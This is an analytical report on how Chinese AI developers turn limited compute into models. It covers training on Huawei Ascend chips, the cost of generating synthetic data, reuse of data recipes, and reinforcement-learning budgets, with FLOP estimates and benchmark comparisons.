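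China can build large systems of linked AI chips, but it cannot make many of them, and they are inefficient. The food-delivery company Meituan trained *LongCat-2.0*, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, entirely on such systems, which it calls "AI ASIC superpods". A full CloudMatrix 384 has 49 TB of memory, more than twice as much as the 72-chip Nvidia rack. However, IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) finds that the best Blackwell servers do 2.5 times as much calculation per watt as the CloudMatrix.

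Total FLOP also becomes a constraint again as models grow. LongCat-2.0 uses about 48 billion parameters for each token, or 3% of its total, and Meituan judged that adding experts to make the model even sparser was no longer the best way to improve it. If a model with 20 trillion parameters also used 3% of them for each token, it would have 600 billion active parameters. Training it on LongCat-2.0's 35 trillion tokens would take about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, more than 12 times as much as LongCat-2.0. Even with suitable racks, a developer with only the computing power used to train LongCat-2.0 would need over a year. Small linked systems make large models slower and more expensive, but they have not yet stopped Chinese developers from building models as large as their compute allows.

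### Models trained on Chinese chips

Chinese developers have used Chinese chips for training since at least January 2024, when iFlytek's Spark 3.5 was reportedly the first large language model trained entirely on them. These are the main cases since then:

| Model | Chinese chips used | Stage | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R2 (2025) | Huawei Ascend, number unknown | Training | No successful run; DeepSeek returned to Nvidia |
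| ByteDance Seed-OSS-36B (August 2025) | Undisclosed | Pre-training | Released |
| Zhipu GLM-Image (January 2026) | Huawei Ascend, number unknown | All training | Released |
| Meituan LongCat-2.0 (preview April, release June 2026) | Over 50,000, probably Ascend 910C | All training | Released |
| DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model (June 2026) | About 1,000 Ascend 910C | Post-training by a Huawei-led team | Reported complete |
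| China Telecom Xing4.1-Preview (November 2026) | 8,192 Ascend 910C | All training | Released |

DeepSeek's failed run is the best evidence of how difficult it can be to switch from Nvidia to Huawei's Ascend chips. Chinese regulators encouraged DeepSeek to move to Ascend after R1's success, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*. DeepSeek couldn't complete a training run even with Huawei engineers on site. The newspaper's sources blamed instability, slower links between chips and worse software, according to insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025). DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training and kept Ascend for inference. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* also reports that Huawei's chips delayed DeepSeek's model.

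ByteDance had more success in the same year, but didn't say so publicly until December 2026. Zhu Wenjia, who works on post-training at Seed, then said that the team had pre-trained the Seed-OSS models on Chinese chips, as 东方财富网's *字节Seed：未来国产算力可能会为大规模训练提供关键支撑* (2026) reports. Zhu did not name the chip or say how many were used. ByteDance Seed's *Seed-OSS Open-Source Models Release* (2025) describes a 36-billion-parameter model trained on 12 trillion tokens, which comes to about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP by the 6ND rule, or around two-thirds of Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-R1. The run was substantial, but Seed-OSS was a side release and not the model behind Doubao. Zhu described the experience as preparation for larger runs on the next generation of Chinese chips.

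GLM-Image is weaker evidence about language models because it generates pictures. Zhipu trained it on Huawei's Atlas 800T A2 servers with MindSpore, Huawei's machine-learning framework, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Debuts First Major Model Trained Fully on Huawei’s AI Chip*. The model was competitive but did not lead its field. *Refining Words in Pictures* reports that it scored 95.2% in one test of rendering English text, compared with 95.6% for Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2512 and 98.9% for ByteDance's Seedream 4.5.

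LongCat-2.0 is the largest known case. When Meituan released the preview in April 2026, GMT8 Press, citing the Chinese outlet Jiemian, reported that the cluster had 50,000 to 60,000 chips. Meituan says that pre-training covered more than 35 trillion tokens without any failure that forced it to go back to an earlier saved copy of the model. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of fixing problems in real software, Meituan measured a score of 59.5% for LongCat-2.0, compared with published scores of 58.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 69.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, LongCat-2.0 scored 88.9%, compared with 93.6% for GPT-5.5 and 92.4% for Claude Opus 4.8.

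Meituan's LongCat-2.0 training run was large but probably inefficient. It took about 10^25 FLOP by the 6ND rule. Tabbit's *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026), a digest of Meituan's technical post, says the run lasted more than a month. Meituan doesn't name the chip, but it acknowledges a Huawei communication library, so outsiders infer that it used the Ascend 910C. If they are right, 50,000 chips working for 30 days achieved about 10% utilisation, and a longer run would mean lower utilisation. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% utilisation for pre-training on Nvidia chips. At 25%, fewer than 16,000 H800s could have done the same work in 30 days.

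This estimate could be too low. The 6ND rule omits some of the computation needed for long texts, and if the chips were the older Ascend 910B, which is half as fast, utilisation would be about 20%. But Meituan clearly had to work hard to keep the cluster running. Tabbit reports that linking machines in groups of up to 48 raised pre-training throughput by about 30%, and that engineers cut failures by more than 70%. They also added automatic fault recovery and checks for accidental bit flips. These figures come from Meituan.

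According to the Shenzhen government, a Huawei-led team post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model in June 2026, adjusting all its parameters on a 1,000-chip cluster (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). The cluster had about 128 TB of memory, well above the 26 TB that the model's parameters and training values need in the common setup. The run shows that Ascend chips can handle a model of this size, but pre-training would require far more calculation and many more chips working in step.

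Training on Chinese chips can take extra engineering time as well as computing time. China Telecom's researchers redesigned the architecture of Xing4.1-Preview to suit Huawei's 910C chip, according to Radar Digital's *China Telecom trains 285B AI with Huawei chips* (2026). The model has 285 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active. LongCat-2.0 is more than five times as large, although Faisal (2026), in *China Telecom Open-Sources a 285B AI Model Trained Entirely on Huawei Chips*, calls Xing4.1-Preview the largest open model trained entirely on Chinese technology.

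Just before the full release of LongCat-2.0, Shen (2026) wrote in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* that none of China's top models was known to have been pre-trained on Chinese chips. LongCat-2.0 is arguably an exception, but none of the six developers that matter most here is publicly known to have pre-trained its current flagship language model on Chinese chips.

### Inference on Chinese chips

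Chinese chips have a stronger record in inference than in training, and some of their most impressive recent figures apply only to inference. In November 2026 DeepSeek published new operators, programs that each carry out one type of calculation, for Huawei's Ascend 950. One operator, used when a model reads a prompt, reached 425 TFLOP/s, or 98.5% of the chip's peak, according to *字节跳动回应国产芯片采用进度* (吕, 2026). This figure is not comparable with the roughly 10% estimated for LongCat-2.0, because it covers one calculation under good conditions, while a training run's utilisation also counts the time chips spend waiting for data, for each other and for repairs. Inference also copes better with failures, because a broken server affects only the requests it is handling.

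MiniMax has adapted its new M4 model to run on the Ascend 950DT and on a chip from Alibaba's subsidiary T-Head. The chips' limited memory forced MiniMax to change the model's design. 吕 reports that M4 stores a quarter as much data per token of text as its predecessor and moves most of it from the chips' memory to solid-state drives. MiniMax says the changes made M4 write eight times as many tokens per second. The changes make Chinese chips more useful for serving customers and may free Nvidia chips for training, but they don't show that MiniMax could have trained M4 on the Chinese chips.

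DeepSeek reportedly plans to train its V5 model mainly on Ascend 950 chips in 2027 (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*). TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) traces the news to STAR Market Daily, a Chinese outlet that cited several people in the industry. If the plan goes ahead, DeepSeek, which had to give up on training R2 with Ascend chips, will be trying again with a newer chip and two more years of software work.

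## How compute is turned into synthetic training data

Developers use part of their compute to write, rewrite and check text for training later models. This synthetic data can take more compute to produce than the training run that uses it. Developers use that compute because good text written by people is scarce. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human text was about 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and repetition, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Much of that is ordinary web text. *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot's technical report on its model, notes that examples of multi-step reasoning, long-term planning and tool use are rare in natural data. In its Kimi K2 announcement, Moonshot repeats OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's comparison of human data to a finite "fossil fuel" and adds that the supply is growing far more slowly than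 compute.

The easiest way to stretch a small supply of data is to train on it more than once. Muennighoff and colleagues found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) that up to four passes over the same text were almost as good as new text, and that further passes added less and less. Too much repetition can also make a model worse. In *Principled Synthetic Data Enables the First Scaling Laws for LLMs in Recommendation* (2026), researchers mixed a small set of recommendation data into a larger body of training text. The models' predictions on unseen examples began to worsen after about 16 repeats of that set. This happened after 20 billion tokens of training when the set made up 15% of the mix, and after 160 billion when it made up 2%, whatever the size of the model. Recommendation data are unusual, so the threshold may be different for books or code.

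### How Moonshot rewrote text for Kimi K2

Moonshot had a language model rephrase good documents so that K2 could train on the same facts many times without memorising one wording.

For factual text, Moonshot first splits each document into pieces, because models tend to lose detail when they rewrite a long document in one go. The pieces in the report's diagram are 256 tokens long. A model rewrites them in order, with its earlier output as context, which keeps the passage coherent. Its instructions vary to produce different styles and points of view. Software then joins the rewritten pieces into a full passage, and Moonshot compares the passage's meaning with the source to catch changed or invented facts.

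Mathematics got a different treatment. Moonshot turned good mathematical documents into something like study notes, and translated material from other languages into English.

A developer then has to mix the synthetic text with the original text. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) describes one method, in which a model rewrote each web document as an encyclopedia article. The researchers drew training text from two streams, one with only the original documents and one with both the originals and the rewrites. The rewrites averaged 708 tokens, against 1,243 for the originals, so ten rewrites of a document add less than six times its length.

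Moonshot compared rewriting with plain repetition by training an early version of K2 in three ways and testing it on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| Text used | Passes over the text | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 23.8% |
| One rewritten version | 10 | 27.4% |
| Ten rewritten versions | 1 | 28.9% |

The first rewriting produced 70% of the total gain, and nine more versions produced the rest. For each version, a model has to read the original and write the new text, and each step takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token. If a model with K2's 32 billion active parameters rewrites a trillion tokens once, it uses about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, or 4% of the compute used to pre-train K2. Ten versions would use 43%. Moonshot rewrote each large collection at most twice, which is consistent with these numbers, although it doesn't give compute as the reason.

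The test covers only factual recall, where rewriting should help most. The *Kimi K2* report calls the use of synthetic data for continued scaling an open area of research. The problems it lists include invented facts, unintended toxicity and the difficulty of covering many subjects.

### How many tokens US and Chinese developers use

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind don't publish the number of tokens they train on. Zhu Wenjia, the ByteDance post-training lead who disclosed the chips behind Seed-OSS, said in the same speech on 3 December 2026 that frontier labs may pre-train on close to 200 trillion tokens, at least half of them synthetic. That total would be several times as many as Chinese companies use. Making 100 trillion synthetic tokens might require generating 1,000 trillion in total (Cailianshe, *事关AI大模型，字节罕见发声！*, 2026).

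Zhu attributed the 200 trillion figure to industry speculation, but Yicai Global credits it to Seed's own estimates, which makes it sound firmer than it is. ByteDance builds the same kind of model and should be able to judge whether such a guess is plausible. But Zhu was also explaining why ByteDance concentrates its money and chips on Seed rather than investing in other developers of general-purpose models, and a large gap supports that argument.

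The 1,000 trillion figure is also open to interpretation. Yicai Global reports that only part of the generated material meets training requirements. 智能涌现's *字节Seed首次分享大模型技术思考和路线* (2026), a Chinese account from the day of the speech, describes 1,000 trillion tokens' worth of inference resources, which could include the reasoning a model writes before its answer or its comments when it grades a draft. These tokens take as much compute to generate as discarded text, so the distinction makes little difference to the total compute used.

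Chinese developers publish more. The table gives figures for some of their main models, with training compute calculated by the 6ND rule. The figures for DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 come from the developers' technical reports, and those for the two V4 models come from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

| Model | Year | Active parameters | Pre-training tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
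| Qwen3 (largest version) | 2025 | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 2025 | 36 billion | 12 trillion | 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| LongCat-2.0 | 2026 | 48 billion | over 35 trillion | 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP |

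DeepSeek more than doubled its token count between V3 and V4, but Qwen3's 36 trillion from 2025 is still the highest in the table. The extra compute in the 2026 flagships went mostly into more active parameters. The token counts also omit some training. Moonshot made Kimi K2.5 by training K2 on another 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and images, so K2.5 was trained on about 30 trillion in total.

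If US developers use 200 trillion tokens, they use about six times as many as DeepSeek did for V4-Pro. A tenfold compute gap split evenly between model size and data would give only a 3.2-fold difference in tokens. Either US developers put more of their extra compute into data than into model size, or the speculative figure of 200 trillion is too high. The published token counts are not enough to tell which, because companies rarely say how much of their text is synthetic or how often they repeated it.

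### What 1,000 trillion tokens cost to generate

Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters, according to its model card, so the earlier example of a model with 100 billion is a realistic size for a Chinese developer. Generating a token, at 2 FLOP per active parameter, costs a third as much as training on it. If a model of this size both generates the data and then serves as the design for the next model, the two costs are:

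Generating 1,000 trillion tokens: 2 × 10^11 × 10^15 = 2 × 10^26 FLOP

Training on 200 trillion tokens: 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^14 = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

On these assumptions, a developer uses 1.7 times as much compute to generate the synthetic half of its data as it does to train on the full dataset. Counting only the FLOP in the training run would miss more than 60% of the total.

The conversion to time assumes that a B300 has a peak speed of 4.5 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second, and that generation achieves 10% of that peak and training 20%. Generation has the lower percentage because memory bandwidth limits its speed. The last column shows how long both jobs would take if the developer could spare only a tenth of its compute.

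| Developer | B300 equivalents | Generation | Training | Both, on a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 35,000 | 147 days | 44 days | 5.2 years |
| ByteDance | 350,000 | 15 days | 4.4 days | 191 days |
| OpenAI or Anthropic | 1.8 million | 2.9 days | 0.9 days | 37 days |

The assumed utilisation could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but that wouldn't change the comparison much. OpenAI and Anthropic could produce a dataset like this as one project among many, and ByteDance could do it over half a year. DeepSeek would have to give up almost everything else for six months, and if the first attempt used a poor method, it wouldn't have enough compute for a second.

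A developer can cut the cost of generation by using a smaller model or by throwing less away. If M is the number of active parameters in the generating model, N the number in the model it trains, s the synthetic share of the training tokens, and k the share of generated tokens that it keeps, then

generation compute / training compute = (M / N) × s / (3k)

Zhu's figures, with s at 0.5 and k at 0.1, give the ratio of 1.7 when M and N are equal. A generator the size of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 13 billion active parameters, would lower the ratio to 0.22 and DeepSeek's 147 days to 19. Keeping half of the output instead of a tenth would lower the ratio to 0.33, even with M and N equal. The formula leaves out the compute for reading source documents and checking drafts, which can be large when the developer rewrites existing text.

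A developer with less compute for training also needs less data. Suppose that half of V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens had been synthetic and that DeepSeek had kept a tenth of what it generated. With a generator as large as V4-Pro, producing the data would have taken 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 12 days on all of DeepSeek's estimated compute. DeepSeek doesn't disclose the real share, but it clearly had enough compute to generate a dataset of that size. The six-month figure is for matching what US labs may be doing.

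The shortage of compute probably hurts Chinese developers less in generation than in training, because generation depends more on memory bandwidth, where they are less far behind. Generation also doesn't need one large cluster, since each document is a separate job. A developer can run it on old H20s, on Chinese chips too unreliable for a long training run, or on servers that are idle at night. Small, unconnected sites could each generate a share of the text.

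### Whether more synthetic data makes better models

There is good evidence that synthetic data can help. DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, reports in *BeyondWeb* (2025) that models trained on its rewritten text learned up to 7.7 times faster than models trained on open web data, and 2.7 times faster than models trained on a synthetic dataset from Nvidia. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on 180 billion tokens of DatologyAI's text did better than an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same amount of Cosmopedia, an older synthetic dataset. DatologyAI has a product to sell, but a large difference between two synthetic datasets is not a point in favor of synthetic data in general. It means that a developer can use a lot of compute to generate text that is much worse than it could have been.

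The best share of synthetic text in training data seems to be well below 100%. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) mixed synthetic text with ordinary web pages in ten proportions, from none to all, to find which mix gave the lowest error on unseen text. For rewritten web text, the best share was about 30% at every scale tested. For text rewritten as questions and answers, the best share fell from around 50% in small experiments to about 30% in larger ones. In the same study, models trained on a mix with one-third rewritten text could reach a given error five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone, while training only on rewritten text was no faster.

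These results appear to conflict with Zhu's statement that at least half of the frontier labs' data may be synthetic. The labs may have better methods than the ones in the study. They may also have little choice, since a developer that wants 200 trillion tokens and has only 100 trillion good human-written ones must either add synthetic text or repeat the human text more. Their synthetic data may also be of a different kind. Zhu stressed that the generated text needs a high density of reasoning and logic, which is rare in ordinary web pages. The study's 30% is the best share of synthetic data for predicting general text, and a developer that wants a model to write software might accept slightly worse predictions of other text.

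Models trained on the output of other models may gradually lose rare facts and unusual wordings, a common worry known as "model collapse". *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* found no sign of this for rewritten text at the scales it tested, but did find it for textbook-style passages that a model wrote without a source document. Rewritten text retains information from its human-written source, so it isn't limited to what the model learned in training, as text written from scratch is.

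The same study found that generators larger than about 8 billion parameters didn't reliably produce better text for pre-training. If that holds for other kinds of data, the cost example with a 100-billion-parameter generator overstates what a careful developer needs to spend. The finding may not hold for difficult reasoning, where a small model gets too many answers wrong.

Researchers also disagree about how much synthetic data a developer has to check and discard. Moonshot checked its rewritten passages against the originals. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models unrelated to Moonshot's K2, describes many pipelines that never verify the final answer. Its developers relied instead on variety and real source material. They collected pull requests (proposed changes to software) from the code-sharing site GitHub and used them to create four kinds of programming data. They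 used the 1.3 million office documents in the same projects to create tasks such as editing files. In all, they assembled 1.17 trillion tokens for the later stages of training, and their own pipelines produced three-quarters of the recorded task attempts.

If this approach works as well at the frontier, a developer wouldn't have to generate ten tokens for each one it keeps, and most of the largest item in the cost example would disappear. But the K2-Horizon developers had strong generators, including Kimi K3 for some of the data, and started from code that people had already written for a purpose. A developer using a weaker model to invent new mathematics problems would probably have to discard much more of the output.

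More data also can't fully replace a larger model, so a developer short of compute can't make up for the shortage by using all of it on data. DeepSeek trained V4-Flash and the larger V4-Pro on almost the same number of tokens, 32 trillion and 33 trillion. On a verified version of SimpleQA, which tests recall of obscure facts, the pre-trained V4-Flash scored 30.1 and V4-Pro 55.2. The difference was much smaller on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, where they scored 68.3 and 73.5. Zhu said that larger models are worth training only if the amount of good data also grows a lot.

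DeepSeek's results show how much training can improve without more compute. Before post-training, V4-Flash beat the older V3.2 on most of DeepSeek's tests, even though V3.2 has almost three times as many active parameters and took more compute to train. *DeepSeek-V4* attributes the improvement to better data and to changes in the model's architecture and training method, but doesn't separate their effects. V4-Flash did worse on some tests, including MATH, a set of competition problems, where it scored 57.4 to V3.2's 60.5.

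### What developers can keep and reuse

Generating synthetic text uses up compute, but a developer can keep the text for years. A hundred trillion tokens take up a few hundred terabytes, and storing them costs very little compared with generating them. If the developer uses the same text for three successive models, the compute used to generate it in the example falls from 2 × 10^26 FLOP to about 7 × 10^25 FLOP per model. The developer can also reuse the software that selects the text and the instructions and procedures for generating it, which developers call recipes.

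Companies reuse data pipelines from one model to the next. Moonshot carried over most of its data processing from Kimi K1.5 to K2 and added a rewriting step. The most detailed example comes from South Korea, where SK Telecom trained a model on 8.2 trillion tokens. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) says the data pipeline was largely unchanged from the previous model. The pipeline includes a program that recovers text from PDFs, two procedures for synthetic data, and filters that remove duplicates, score quality and sort documents by difficulty. SK Telecom then added new material, especially longer documents and examples of software engineering and tool use.

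A recipe for training data may be worth more than the text it produces. Text from a weaker model stays as it was, but a developer can run an old recipe again with a better generator, as SK Telecom did when it generated new synthetic data with stronger open models as well as its own. 孙 (2026), in *Pretraining Data Strategy for Large Language Models*, a talk at Peking University, described a shift from treating data as a fixed collection to treating it as an executable recipe that sets out which topics and sources to use, how often to repeat them and at what stage of training. In its Kimi K3 announcement (2026), Moonshot names refined data recipes among the reasons for K3's greater efficiency.

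Open models make synthetic data cheaper to produce because developers can generate it without paying to train the generating model. The K2-Horizon developers used Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, soon after those models were released, to create tasks and examples, and found that their own model improved. Chinese developers can use each other's open models in this way. Some also take data from closed US models, which raises separate technical and legal questions.

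Finding a good recipe for synthetic data is hard to do with little compute. Moonshot ran three separate training experiments to compare three ways of presenting the same text, and a developer has to run many such tests to learn which source, style and mix works. Zhu listed both greater investment in synthetic data and better know-how among the frontier labs' advantages. Seed is building its own data pipelines and buying data, partly to gain experience in constructing and filtering datasets. Developers can skip some of these experiments by using published reports such as Moonshot's, but the reports leave out a lot. Moonshot doesn't give the exact prompts, the rewriting model or the synthetic share of K2's 15.5 trillion tokens, so a competitor would have to use its own chips to work them out.

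## Data gained from users and from reinforcement learning

Developers can also train on records of models performing tasks. Some come from users, who bring real tasks and react to the results. Others come from reinforcement learning, in which the developer supplies the tasks and scores the model's attempts.

### How use becomes training data

A good model attracts users, and its developer can record what they ask for, what the model does and how they respond. Where the developer's terms and the law allow, it can use these data to find the model's weaknesses and train a better one, which then attracts more users.

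The value of the records depends on the task. A chat about a holiday leaves some text and perhaps a thumbs-up. A coding agent is a model that carries out a job in many steps with software tools, and a programmer's session with one leaves the original code, the request, every command the agent ran, the test results and the programmer's corrections. An AI developer can turn that session, unlike most chats, into a training task with a clear way to tell success from failure.

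ByteDance has a huge number of users, but few of the programmers whose use would give it the most useful data. 陈 and 高 (2026) report in *字节讨论训超5万亿参数模型* that Doubao has more than 200 million daily users, yet over half of the tokens used on ByteDance's Doubao models go to generating video and images. ByteDance can get feedback from real programming work by having its own teams use its models, but 陈 and 高 say this isn't enough. In July 2026 the company's founder, Zhang Yiming, told the Seed team that he wanted to pool the resources of Doubao, the cloud business Volcano Engine and the office software Feishu to gain an advantage in compute and data. Meanwhile, Zhipu and Moonshot had passed $1 billion and $300 million in annualised revenue, respectively, thanks to their coding models. A lack of data only partly explains why ByteDance is behind in coding, because it also started late. 陈 and 高 say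 that large Chinese companies realised how much coding mattered only after Anthropic had won over many programmers.

### Serving users takes chips away from training

A token costs the same to generate whether it is for a user or for a reinforcement learning attempt. A programmer who pays for the service covers that cost and supplies a realistic task, so the AI developer gets a record of the work almost free. The developer pays for the compute itself when it offers free chat, and the data it gets is less useful.

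After launching Kimi K3 in July 2026, Moonshot lacked the compute to accept new consumer subscribers, who would have brought it money and new tasks. Requests nearly filled its computing cluster in the 48 hours after the launch, and it suspended new consumer subscriptions, according to TechNode's *Kimi K3 overwhelms capacity just days after launch, suspends new consumer subscriptions* (2026). Caixin Global's *Tech Brief (Jul. 20)* (2026) reports that Moonshot reserved its compute for existing subscribers and planned to reopen subscriptions gradually as it added more.

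DeepSeek had similar trouble four months later, which suggests that the cause was more than underestimated demand for a new model. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power* describes users who reached a daily limit after less than two hours and received a notice about busy servers. The longest input they could send at once also fell to about 40,000 characters, which is plenty for a chat but very little for a software project.

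Prices are less clear evidence of a chip shortage. *Chinese AI firms shift toward monetization* (Chen, 2026) reported in August that leading Chinese developers were raising prices and introducing commercial licences. But *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhou, 2026) describes price cuts of up to 99% over the six months to November, and separate prices for peak and off-peak hours. Both can be true, since a more efficient model makes each token cheaper even if the developer still has too few chips at busy times. Peak pricing is the better sign of a shortage because it gives customers a reason to wait until chips are free.

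### How reinforcement learning turns compute into data

DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a reinforcement learning method called group relative policy optimization, in which the model attempts each task several times and the algorithm compares each attempt's score with the group's average:

A_i = R_i − mean(R_1, …, R_G)

R_i is the score of attempt i, G is the number of attempts and A_i is the attempt's "advantage". The algorithm raises the probability of tokens in above-average attempts and lowers it for tokens in below-average ones, with limits on how far one update can change the model. If two of eight attempts succeed and score 1 while the others score 0, the average is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure has an advantage of −0.25.

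If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. When each attempt has the same probability p of success, the chance that a group contains both successes and failures is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Useful groups with 8 attempts | Useful groups with 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 47% |
| 5% | 34% | 96% |
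| 25% | 90% | nearly 100% |
| 90% | 57% | nearly 100% |

A developer that runs eight attempts per task wastes most of the compute it uses on tasks its model can rarely solve. Running 64 attempts lets it learn from many of those tasks, but takes eight times as much compute per task. More compute therefore lets a developer get training data from harder tasks, the ones that can teach a strong model something new.

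The developer also needs tasks that it can score. DeepSeek assembled about 85,000 for agents:

| Type of task | Number | Source of the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the web | 50,275 | Written by models |
| Repairing software | 24,667 | Extracted from existing material |
| Solving problems by running code | 5,908 | Extracted from existing material |
| Other work with tools, such as planning a trip | 4,417 | Written by models |

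For the software tasks, DeepSeek collected GitHub bug reports and the changes that fixed them. An agent installed each program and ran its tests. DeepSeek kept a task only if the known fix made at least one failing test pass and didn't break any others. For the trip-planning group, a model invented the tools, the task, a solution and a program to check it, then made the task harder step by step. DeepSeek kept only tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts. At 100 attempts each, screening the 4,417 tasks it kept would have taken more than 440,000 attempts, not counting those spent on rejected tasks.

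*DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that none of the search or coding prompts came from real user sessions. The model still scored 35.2% on Tool-Decathlon, a test with tools that were not used in its reinforcement learning, compared with 38.6% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 17.6% for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. A developer can evidently build a capable agent without a large supply of usage data. Users probably matter more for work that no program can check, such as judging whether a report is useful. For such general requests, DeepSeek had a model grade the answers against written criteria, but its grades may not match users' preferences.

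### Post-training budgets

DeepSeek's spending on post-training grew sharply in a year. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 5,000 H800 chip-hours for post-training out of 2.788 million for the whole run, or less than 0.2%. For V3.2, a year later, the post-training budget was more than 10% of the cost of pre-training. If that pre-training cost refers to the 2.664 million chip-hours spent on pre-training V3, V3.2's post-training took at least 266,000 chip-hours, over 50 times as many as V3's. At the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumes, the cost would have risen from $10,000 to more than $530,000. Part of the increase comes from accounting, because V3 also learned from the outputs of DeepSeek's R1 models, and the 5,000 hours probably don't include training those models.

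A budget of this size buys a lot of data. Generation and training together cost about 8 FLOP per active parameter for each token of an attempt. With V3's 37 billion active parameters, a tenth of its pre-training compute would pay for

3.3 × 10^23 / (8 × 3.7 × 10^10) ≈ 1.1 × 10^12 tokens

or about 1.1 trillion tokens of attempts. Generation uses chips less fully, so the same number of chip-hours would probably buy fewer.

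Some of this output becomes training data in the ordinary sense. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics, programming and search. These models then generated training examples for the final model, which nearly matched them and closed the remaining gap with further reinforcement learning. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot did much the same for Kimi K3, using nine specialist models to cover three areas at three levels of reasoning effort.

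Moonshot reports that it created 51.2 million sandboxes, isolated computers in which an agent can work without damaging anything, for K3's training and evaluation. *Kimi K3 Technical Report Clearly explained* adds that the sandboxes came from 1.5 million different starting setups, and that an agent spends up to 98% of its time waiting for the model. The AI chips that run the model are therefore a much tighter limit than the sandboxes. If every sandbox had hosted one attempt of 50,000 tokens, generating the attempts and training on them would have taken about 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, around 70% of the compute used to pre-train Kimi K2. The attempt length is a guess, and some sandboxes were for evaluation, but reinforcement learning on this scale clearly takes substantial compute compared with pre-training.

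*DeepSeek-V3.2* lists insufficient compute for post-training as one of three reasons why open models fall behind closed ones on hard tasks. DeepSeek reports that its models kept improving as it used more compute for reinforcement learning, and it expects further increases to help. The frontier labs don't publish comparable figures. If they devote the same share of their compute to reinforcement learning as Chinese developers do, the tenfold gap in compute gives their models about ten times as many attempts to learn from, or longer attempts at harder tasks.

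### What EdgeBench found about experience

ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) measures how agents improve while they work on one task for at least 12 hours. Its 134 tasks include scientific analysis, large software projects, mathematical proofs and games. Human experts needed an average of 57 hours for each. An agent can test its work as often as it likes and can submit versions to a hidden grader, which returns a score or comments. In about 38,000 hours of such runs, the average score followed the curve

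S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

Here t is the time spent on the task, S_max is the highest score the agent would eventually reach, t_mid is the time it takes to reach half that score, and β is how sharply the score rises around that point. *EdgeBench* proposes that each solved part of a task helps with the remaining parts, so progress is fastest when the agent has solved about half. The curve fits the averages almost perfectly, but three other S-shaped curves fit nearly as well, so the exact formula matters less than the general pattern of diminishing returns.

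| Model | Score after 2 hours | Score after 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 39.3 |
| Zhipu's GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (preview) | 23.3 | 31.0 |

More time did not let the Chinese models catch up. GLM-5.1 scored lower after 12 hours than Opus 4.8 did after two. The gap at 12 hours varied a lot by subject, with GLM-5.1 scoring 43.5 to Opus 4.8's 47.0 on professional office work but 24.6 to 55.0 on mathematical proofs. Part of the overall gap comes from the test setup, because Opus 4.8 could usually use a context of a million tokens and GLM-5.1 only 200,000. When the researchers limited Opus 4.8 to 200,000 tokens on 42 of the tasks, its score fell by 4.4 points, about a third of its 13.9-point lead over GLM-5.1 on the full set.

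Agents also gained from experience, not just from more tries. On 17 tasks, Opus 4.8 averaged 43.0 in 12 continuous hours of work, compared with 36.1 for the best of six separate two-hour attempts. Newer models also learned faster. On 18 tasks where models began with similar scores, the best models' improvement over two hours doubled about every three months.

The models' parameters stayed fixed during these runs, so what an agent learned remained in its notes, files and recent text. EdgeBench therefore doesn't measure how much a model improves when a developer trains it on such experience. But a long run with regular scores produces the kind of record reinforcement learning needs. In one 12-hour run, only 27 of an agent's 224 submissions noticeably improved its best score. Work like this yields few successes per hour of compute, and a developer with more chips can collect more of them.

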